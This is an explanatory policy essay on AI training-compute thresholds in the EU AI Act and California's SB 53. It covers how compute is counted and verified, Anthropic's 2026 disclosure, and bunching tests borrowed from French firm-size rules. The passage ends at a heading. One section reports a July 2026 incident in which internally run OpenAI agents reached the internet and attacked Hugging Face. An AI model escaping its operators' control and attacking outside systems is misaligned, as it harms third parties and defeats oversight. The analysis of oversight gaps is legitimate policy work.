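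Under the guidelines, a developer that merges, averages or starts from existing parameters must count the compute used to train them. For example, a developer that enlarges its old model and continues training must include the old run. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe "kickstarting", in which a new model learns from a trained model's demonstrations and may eventually surpass it. The new model learns from the teacher's behaviour without reusing its parameters, so the teacher's training compute is probably excluded, as it is in distillation.

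The EU's rule on synthetic data is stricter than the American order was, and the difference can matter. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Developers now also use models to filter data and to build practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule presumably covers this work, but the guidelines give no method for counting it. They explicitly exclude the training of reward models, which OpenAI researchers credited for part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

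The EU's count excludes extra computation at the time of use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer. Within certain limits, a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. This is expensive for a product with millions of users, because the developer pays for the extra computation with every answer but for training only once. It is much cheaper for someone who needs only a few very good answers, and such users may include the people who pose the greatest safety concern.

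Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count this computation, but it depends on how people will use the model, which nobody knows before release. The same applies to tools such as web search and programming environments, which Epoch AI shows can raise performance without further training. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 is a better remedy here, provided its staff notice the model.

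### Checking the figure

Wheatley could measure a laser pointer's power without the seller's help, and his reading for the strongest one had an uncertainty of only about 7%. Training compute can't be measured this way from a finished AI model. Someone with a copy can count its parameters but can't tell how many tokens the developer trained it on or how much synthetic text the developer discarded, and many companies don't release copies.

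Officials therefore have to reconstruct the figure from the developer's own records. They can check the two estimates against each other, as Erben and colleagues suggest. People who work with a provider can also report violations through a confidential tool, according to EUbusiness. The Commission's power to test models is less useful here, because tests measure capability rather than compute. A strong result might raise suspicion about a low compute figure, but better methods could explain it equally well. Anthropic's disclosure about its recent Claude models shows how much such methods can achieve.

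A developer's statement of its compute is thus more like the label on a laser pointer than an independent measurement. But a large training run also leaves invoices, electricity bills and computer logs, and employees know what happened. To understate its compute by half, a developer would have to falsify many records consistently, while a pointer seller only had to print "1 mW".

### Could a developer train a large model in secret?

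Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that false declarations are very unlikely at this scale. A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government, with a good chance that someone would eventually find out. Companies that can spend that much, such as Nvidia, usually have a lot to lose.

The argument is weaker at the EU's threshold than at higher ones, because many companies, including little-known ones, can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental at about US$7 million, and Pistillo and Villalobos' estimate of about US$100 million for 10^26 operations implies a similar figure. For most of these companies, lying still isn't worth the risk of a fine, since it would only spare them testing and reporting duties. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up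 to €300 million, and even a small one could be fined up to €15 million, which is more than the chip rental.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* replies that developers may become able to hide the scale of a run by spreading it over several data centres. Its main target is a proposed type of rule that would require data centres to check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. A customer could split a run into three or four parts, each below that limit, so that no data centre would have to check.

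The author acknowledges obstacles to decentralised training. The chips have to exchange updates to the model constantly, and long distances delay those updates even at the speed of light. It was uncertain whether a run could be divided between data centres with different owners or different types of chip. The author thought it unlikely that people would ever train a leading model on millions of home computers, and did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to hide their runs. But nearly everyone in AI has a legitimate reason to improve decentralised training. Large companies want to combine sites that can't each get enough electricity, universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers have to make the most of theirs under American export controls.

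The EU's limit applies to the model, not to each data centre, so a developer can't lawfully avoid it by splitting a run. Four parts of 3 × 10^24 FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10^25 wherever the chips are, and the developer has to notify the Commission. Splitting the run among cloud companies would make a false declaration harder to detect, because none of them could contradict the developer's figure from its own records. A well-known company would still have employees and accounts that could expose it. The greater risk is a developer that the Commission doesn't know about, which could split a run of this size among several cloud companies for a few million dollars.

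## US state laws at 10^26 and the Claude models below them

American state laws on the most powerful AI models begin at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Few companies train at this scale and most are well known, so secret runs are less of a worry than at 10^25. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the limit. Anthropic says better methods have made larger runs less necessary, whereas critics of compute thresholds had expected developers to stay below the limit by trimming their runs.

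### From a federal order to three state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to report models above that limit to the federal government and show how they had tested them. A lower limit of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

A co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted the general limit into money in 2024. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that complete 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second on 8-bit numbers and rent for $2 an hour:

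10^26 / (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

That comes to about $69 million, in line with Heim and Koessler's estimate. Clark added 50% for bugs and failures, for a total of $104 million, and thought very few American companies had spent that much on one training run.

California's legislature used the same threshold in its 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing among other things that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could leave out smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

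President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. By then the 10^26 threshold was also in the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that used it to define "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). The Trump administration dropped that rule too, but California kept the threshold in SB 53. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, after a group of experts had advised him in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The law has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

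The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

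### How California counts operations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The legal text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well.

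Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, later continues the training with another 2 × 10^25, and then spends 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the limit, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model.

The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, which the EU's guidelines cover separately, and it sets no margin of error. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training text with another model could therefore have a higher compute total in the EU than in California.

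A second definition, "frontier developer", covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. Because intention is enough, a company that plans to exceed the limit becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. The status also seems to be permanent, since a company that has trained one such model will always have done so.

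The wording leaves a gap much like the one in the EU's rule on modified models. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total is above 10^26. But neither company has used that much itself, so apparently neither becomes a frontier developer.

### Duties for large and small developers

SB 53 classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that passes that figure in 2026 therefore becomes large in 2027. Because affiliates count, a rich company can't avoid the classification by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

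Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and later raised it. Revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous a developer's work might be, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would count as small. But developers are unlikely to game the test, since hardly any would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

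Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations fall only on large developers. National Law Review describes the transparency report that every frontier developer must produce, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists the deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
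| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Every frontier developer | Its frontier models |
| Leave employees free to report catastrophic risks | Every frontier developer | Its staff |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Its frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Its frontier models |

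Although the law applies to companies, nearly all of these duties concern only their models above 10^26. A developer with one large model and six smaller ones must publish a transparency report only for the large one. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it.

### Limits set in money

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the developer would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training started. Owning the chips or negotiating a discount would have made no difference.

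Because both conditions had to hold, the higher of the two limits would have applied. At Clark's price, before the allowance for failures, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so a run of 1.4 × 10^26 would have been exempt. If rental prices then fell by half, the exemption would have reached 2.9 × 10^26. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation each year, which would have pushed the effective limit up further. Whether a rising limit is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. A dollar limit restricts the law to big spenders, but it also exempts models of a given strength as they become cheaper to train, which is when more people can train them.

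A developer could also have lowered the cost without lowering the compute. H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. On Clark's other assumptions, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million in 16-bit training and $69 million in 8-bit training. Only the 16-bit model would have fallen under SB 1047, although both used the same number of operations. Developers already had good reasons to use shorter numbers, so most of the resulting exemptions would have been incidental.

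Early versions of New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million. They also covered smaller models distilled from these if the smaller model cost at least $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives the same two amounts. At Clark's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 limit.

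This clause depended only on whether the teacher model was above the limit, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's. A developer might still not know whether a competitor's model was above the limit, and the clause would not have applied when the teacher was below 10^26, as most new Claude models were in 2026. New York has since replaced its cost tests with a $500 million revenue test, like California's.

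### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had been overestimating the compute used to train Claude. They said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer, and that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. Developers normally keep such figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the matter had become too important to keep quiet, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post.

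Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Compute would still matter a lot, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a model's total compute would no longer show how capable it was.

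McCandlish confirmed on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers have been moving more of their compute into this stage, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been little help in judging whether a model crosses SB 53's threshold. It is less clear how Anthropic counts compute for a model that continues the training of an earlier one. California adds the compute from both rounds of training, so a figure for the new training alone could be too low.

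Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and chip supplies, replied on the same page. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models, Anthropic's most expensive line when they came out, each used about 3 × 10^26 operations, or the output of some 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks it was more like 25,000 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. Half the chips working at half the speed complete a quarter of the operations:

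3 × 10^26 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 7.5 × 10^25

A careful outsider could be wrong by a factor of four about a well-known model's training compute, and the error put the model on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

Nesov also notes that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26, and he thinks they probably are. If so, SB 53 still covers those two but misses the models just below them, which may be about as capable as the best models of a few months earlier.

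### Better algorithms or a wish to avoid the law

If better algorithms explain the low figures, the compliance is incidental. The arithmetic is plausible. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient, so a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations could now be trained with 10^26.

Better algorithms can't be the whole explanation, though. A developer that becomes three times as efficient can train the same model with a third of the compute, or use all its compute to train a better one. Competition ought to push it towards the better model. Developers have ordinary reasons not to use all the savings that way, since chips used for one large run aren't available for experiments or for serving customers, and a bigger model costs more every time someone uses it. But a wish to avoid the law could lead to the same choice, and better algorithms don't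 rule that out.

The timing favours Anthropic's account. In early 2025, months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick reported this in a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. The federal order was probably still in force while Anthropic was training the model, so Sonnet 3.7 doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without any limit. But the order required only reports to the government, and Sonnet 3.7 evidently cost well under the $69 million or more that a 10^26 run would have cost.

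Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. A suspicious reader could infer from the 2026 figures that the company changed its plans once California passed its law. It is at least as likely that Anthropic did train a much bigger model and that this model is one of the exceptions to "most".

A developer trying to avoid a limit of 10^26 has no reason to stop at 4 × 10^25, because a run of 9.9 × 10^25 would also be under the limit and would produce a better model. Models that used "considerably less", as Anthropic puts it, are therefore unlikely to have been kept below the limit deliberately.

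Anthropic would also have gained little by avoiding SB 53. McCandlish expects an American limit of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them lie between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic sells its models in Europe, where heavier duties start at 10^25, so those models already have European obligations. California's penalties are small by comparison, at no more than $1 million per violation. Anthropic has also been asking for a lower American limit, which would be strange if it had arranged its training to stay under the present one.

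That request is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals more. McCandlish says this rule would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its capable models would be newly covered, though he says Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

The clearest sign of a regulatory motive would be a planning document that gave SB 53 as the reason for a smaller run. Training logs could also show that a run ended early even though the model was still improving at the planned rate and the chips were not needed for other work. A developer might also release two stages of one training run as separate models and leave the first stage out of the second model's compute total. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, so such miscounting could come to light. Planning a smaller run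 is legal, so a whistleblower would have less reason to report it.

### A developer with one model above the line

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue releases eight models in a year. One used 2 × 10^26 operations and the other seven used between 2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25. The largest model makes the company a large frontier developer. The company must publish a safety framework, but the framework needs to apply only to that model. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases that model, and provide regular summaries of the risks from using it internally. The law protects the company's employees when they report a catastrophic risk.

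The developer does not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents for the other seven models. If one of them broke into another company's systems, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state.

Keeping an eighth model below the limit would free this company from the law's model-by-model duties, but it would still be a frontier developer if it had ever trained a model above the limit. A newcomer that has never crossed 10^26 has a different incentive, because staying below it avoids every duty in the law. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with smaller runs, two companies with equally capable models could have very different obligations because one of them trained a large model in 2025.

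SB 53's supporters had not expected this. In a California Legislature bill analysis, they describe companies above 10^26 as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. The limit was supposed to identify those companies by their spending, and it probably did for a while.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish argues that a limit of 10^26 on its own misses capable models. His example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). According to IT之家, McCandlish said the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on the 10^26 limit alone.

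If compute was the reason, at least one model in the attack must have been below 10^26, and Anthropic would not be the only leading developer with capable models below that limit. But compute may not have been the only reason, because SB 53 also restricts which events count as critical incidents. For example, a loss of control counts when it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company normally causes neither. Lowering the compute limit would not change that definition.

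The incident does show that a model can cause serious trouble before its developer releases it. A report required at release would have come too late, whatever the limit. The most relevant duty in SB 53 is to summarize risks from internal use, and it applies only to models above 10^26.

### Proposals to lower the limit to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers, the same figure the EU uses. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider capabilities and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

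California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions in the state's law. It must consider international standards, whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Most of these criteria favour a compute limit over a test of capability, and the reference to international standards also favours 10^25. A compute limit is weakest on outside verification, as Nesov's fourfold error shows.

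In November a separate state report recommended standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of development and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's limit to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz supports the bill and hopes it passes in similar form (*RTFB*, 2026).

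Clark, of Anthropic, objected to the 10^25 threshold in 2024. He estimated that such a run cost about $10 million, including failures, and noted that many more companies had spent that much, including European ones such as Mistral. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, and that governments would need enough skilled staff to interpret the test results. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

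California's revenue test addresses much of this, because a startup with one 10^25 model would owe only the lighter duties. But even those duties would add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller run. If complying costs $500,000, that is 0.5% of a $100 million run but 5% of a $10 million one. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^25 operations would therefore have more reason to trim its run below a 10^25 limit than one planning 1.1 × 10^26 has to trim below 10^26. Lowering the limit could lead some developers to keep their runs just under it, which the present limit seems not to have done.

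Companies also dislike following different definitions in different states. Reason Foundation warns of a patchwork if five or ten more states write their own, and suggests SB 53 as a common model. If California alone moved to 10^25, it would match Europe but differ from New York and Illinois.

The lower limit would also go out of date for the same reason as the present one. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, it takes about two years to fall tenfold:

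log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 10^25 in early 2029, and developers could again be below the limit without trying. If the compute needed only halves each year, this drop would take a little over three years. Meanwhile, the law would cover some weak models that developers had trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 operations. backslashN thinks the same trend is bad for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might soon need only a small one. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

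A threshold based on a company's total spending would be harder to fall below by accident. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Better algorithms make each training run smaller, but by Kaplan's account the leading developers still need enormous amounts of compute for everything around it. The bill would cover a company that spends that much even if none of its models came near 10^26. It would also cover some companies whose models are fairly harmless, so a test like this works better for deciding who has to report than for deciding which models are dangerous.

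## Whether AI training runs cluster below the limits

One company's explanation for a low compute figure is hard to check, but with enough models, researchers could test for clustering just below a limit without knowing anyone's motives. Economists have done this for French companies, which take on many duties when they reach 50 employees.

### French firms that report 49 employees

A French company with 50 employees has to set up a health and safety committee and a works council, an elected body that represents the staff. It must also share profits with its workers and send the government details of its employment contracts every month, and laying off ten or more people at once becomes more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) used company tax returns to study how firms responded.

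In most countries, small firms are common, large ones are rare, and the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. French manufacturing departs from this pattern, with more firms than expected from about 46 to 49 employees, peaking at 49, and fewer from 50 to about 58. The United States has no such bulge. French firms also seemed to stay at 49 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees reported the same number two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

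Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed amount, and that they cost France 3.4% of its GDP. The GDP figure assumes that French wages fall only 70% as far as they would in a flexible market, so some people lose their jobs. With fully flexible wages, the cost is 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it what firms spend on the duties themselves. In a later summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017), the same economists add that the duties may bring benefits that outweigh their cost, but that their method can't measure those benefits.

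### How the test works

Economists call this kind of clustering bunching. They developed a test for it in taxes and now apply it to many other rules, according to *Bunching*, a review of the method (Kleven 2016). Kleven distinguishes kinks, where the burden starts to rise faster, from notches, where it jumps. A compute threshold is a notch, because a developer that exceeds it by one operation takes on the full set of duties.

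The test has four steps:

1. Sort the cases into narrow bands by size and count the cases in each band.
2. Leave out the bands near the limit and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Extend the curve across the omitted bands to get the numbers expected without the limit.
4. Subtract the expected numbers from the real ones to measure the excess below the limit and the shortage above it.

For French firms, the curve is a power law, meaning that the number of firms of a given size is proportional to that size raised to a fixed negative power. Garicano and colleagues estimate the power at about −1.8. If 1,000 firms have 49 employees, the number with 50 should therefore be:

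1,000 × (50/49)^-1.8 ≈ 964

Without a rule that starts at 50 employees, the number of firms should drop by less than 4% between 49 and 50 employees, so a sharp fall needs an explanation. If firms had only moved from above the limit to below it, the excess below would roughly match the shortage above. Garicano and colleagues also found fewer firms than expected far above 50 employees, and most of their cost estimate comes from this wider shortfall. They attribute it to higher labour costs, which would make every large firm a little smaller.

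The test is only as reliable as the fitted curve, so figures from before the rule, or from a country without it, are very useful.

### The spike disappears in payroll records

Employers report their own headcount in French tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated it from payroll records. Employers file these for each worker because social security contributions depend on them, and errors can bring heavy fines. When the researchers applied the tax form's definition of headcount (the average of the four end-of-quarter counts) to the payroll records, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

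Errors in payroll records could smooth out a real spike. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested for this in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Firms often got their headcount wrong even where nothing depended on it, and only 10–20% of tax returns matched the payroll figure. But the share of firms that reported too few people rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee limit. The chance of leaving out exactly one person jumped at firms with 50 employees, the chance of leaving out two jumped at firms with 51, and so on, with traces of the pattern in firms more than 20 employees over the limit. Firms with 48 employees were not unusually likely to report one too many, as they would have been if the errors were random.

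Firms risk little by misreporting their headcount on the tax form because that number generally doesn't affect the tax due. Garicano and colleagues had argued that firms would not dare to lie, since France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. Askenazy and colleagues reply that labour and social security inspectors look for undeclared workers and ignore the declared headcount. Firms' legal duties depend instead on full-time equivalent staff over many months, which employees and unions can rarely calculate. They can look up the declared headcount online, so in practice they use it to demand a works council.

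Firms' duties followed the headcount they declared, even when it was false. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council, and the share jumped to about 60% once the declared number reached 50. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the same firms by their real size, there was practically no jump at 50. Firms that understated their headcount kept growing about as fast as the others.

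Garicano and colleagues also cite evidence that firms really changed their behaviour. Investment per worker and productivity are unusually high just below 50 employees, and firms have no reason to falsify those. But an understated headcount could produce the same pattern. If a firm with 55 employees reports 49, dividing its true investment by 49 makes investment per worker look 12% higher than it is. Some firms probably held back from hiring, and Garicano and colleagues say their cost estimate holds up with payroll data, but the spike seems to come mostly from false declarations.

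The same could happen with compute, where a cluster of declared figures just below 10^25 could come from smaller models or from convenient estimates.

### When trimming a run pays

According to Garicano and colleagues, a firm that reports its size honestly stays below the limit if the duties would cost more than it would gain by growing past it. They estimate that the duties cost a firm with 59 employees about €13,900 a year, while company accounts suggest that such a firm earns about €13,500 more than one with 49. A firm that size would therefore do about as well with 49 employees. One that wanted 52 employees would do better to stop at 49, and one that wanted 80 would do better to grow.

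For an AI developer that has planned a run of C operations, with a limit of L, staying below pays if:

K > [V(C) − V(L)] − [P(C) − P(L)]

K is the cost of the duties, V is what the developer expects to earn from a model of that size, and P is the price of the compute. The last bracket matters because a developer that trims its run also saves money.

Heim and Koessler's estimates of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26 provide P. To get V, suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's earnings, and that the developer had chosen the most profitable size before considering the law. If r is the planned run divided by the limit, the loss from trimming is then:

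price of a run at the limit × (r × ln r − r + 1)

For a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25, this comes to $7 million × 0.0048, or about $34,000.

| Planned run | Loss from trimming to 10^25 | Loss from trimming to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the limit | $34,000 | $340,000 |
| 1.5 times the limit | $760,000 | $7.6 million |
| Twice the limit | $2.7 million | $27 million |
| Five times the limit | $28 million | $280 million |

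The losses in the top row are small because the last tenth of a run is worth only slightly more than it costs. Larger cuts make the losses rise steeply. The losses would be higher in every row if developers couldn't buy more chips at any price, or if a slightly better model won most of the customers.

K, the cost of the duties, is the hardest figure to estimate because most of it is staff time that companies don't report separately. If K is $500,000, trimming would be worthwhile for planned runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 under the lower limit and 1.12 × 10^26 under the higher one. A team of ten people who each cost $300,000 a year would bring K to $3 million and raise those figures to about 2.1 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. Both values of K are guesses rather than published estimates, but with either one, the range of runs worth trimming is narrow, especially at 10^26.

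K also differs between developers. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French duties as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a yearly charge afterwards. AI duties probably work similarly, since a company with one model above the limit already has the staff and procedures for a second. The developers with most to gain from staying under are therefore those that sell in Europe, have no model above 10^25 yet, and had planned a run above that limit but less than about twice it.

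### Models near the two limits

Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information. Its *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026, describes a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950. Few are close to the legal limits, and the table shows seven that are within roughly a factor of three of 10^25 or 10^26. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is based on the company's technical report, and the one for GPT-4 is from Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*.

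| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Precision | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | 10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1–4 × 10^25 | Range only | 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Company figures | 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Low | 10^26 |
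| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 10^26 |

None of these models is just below a limit, but that isn't evidence against clustering, because the list begins at 10^25 and so leaves out any models just below it. Epoch AI also tracks models above 10^23, but it knows less about small models than large ones, so it may be missing some of those just below 10^25.

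All seven came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they belong to the "before" sample. They are an imperfect fit because the EU's limit dates from 2023, which gave developers of the later models time to plan for it. The US executive order was also in force when Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, but probably hadn't been waiting for the limit to go away. A run of that size takes months, so xAI must have planned it, and probably did most of the training, while the order still applied.

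The "after" sample is harder to assemble because the leading developers rarely publish their compute. The test needs a figure for each model, and Anthropic has said only that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. No developer seems to have said publicly that a compute limit led it to shrink a training run, but this is weak evidence that none did, since a company would gain nothing by announcing it.

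### How errors hide a cluster

Outsiders can't look up a model's training compute the way they can look up the speed of an export-limited chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, describes much the same hardware calculation that the Commission offers developers, but outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. If the developer has not named its chips, Epoch's researchers may infer them from the company and the year. They may also have to guess the number format, and a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate.

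Epoch AI defines its confidence grades by 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. For Claude Opus 4, it considers anything between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 plausible, so the model could be on either side of the American limit. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate of 7.5 × 10^25 for the Opus 4 models is half of Epoch AI's figure and puts them below the limit.

Suppose ten developers all trim their runs to 0.9 × 10^25, and outside estimates are within a factor of two of the truth nine times out of ten. On average, four of the ten runs will appear to be above 10^25, two will appear to be between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^25, where all ten actually are, and four will appear to be lower.

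Suppose the training compute of 40 models is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of the limit to three times the limit. If the law doesn't affect developers' choices, about four models should fall between 0.8 and 1.0 times the limit and another four between 1.0 and 1.25 times. If all four developers in the upper band trim their runs to move into the lower one, the lower band will hold about eight models and the upper band none.

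| | 0.8 to 1.0 times the limit | 1.0 to 1.25 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the law | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone slightly above trims, exact figures | 8 | 0 |
| Everyone slightly above trims, estimates with the error above | 4.1 on average | 3.9 on average |

With exact figures, the cluster would be obvious. If eight models fell into two equally likely bands by chance, all eight would land in the lower one only once in 256 times. With the estimates, developers' response to the limit would barely show in the counts, because the two bands would hold an average of 4.1 and 3.9 models. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of models in those two bands alone, more than Epoch AI's whole database contains.

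Garicano and colleagues found the same problem in their model of French firms. The bulge below 50 employees is clear when reported sizes are typically off by about 16%. They write that the effect of the rules becomes "almost impossible to visually identify" when the typical error is 65%.

Some errors are also systematic. If outsiders tend to overestimate Claude's training compute, as Anthropic says, a cluster of Claude models just below 10^26 could appear in public data as a cluster just above it.

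Outside estimates also count slightly different things than the law does. Epoch AI adds up pretraining and later training but leaves out the generation of synthetic data, which the EU includes unless the data is public. If training a model took 9 × 10^24 operations and generating its private synthetic data took another 2.25 × 10^24, Epoch AI would count 9 × 10^24 and the EU would count about 1.1 × 10^25. A researcher using Epoch AI's figure could then classify the model as below the limit even though its developer had crossed it and notified the Commission.

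Finally, the smooth curve that the test needs shifts quickly. The sizes of French firms change little from year to year, but the compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that pace, if the largest runs use 3 × 10^24 operations one year, they use 1.4 × 10^25 the next. A comparison of the years before and after a rule could therefore find a cluster below the limit only because many developers were passing through that size at the time.

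### How many models will cross each limit

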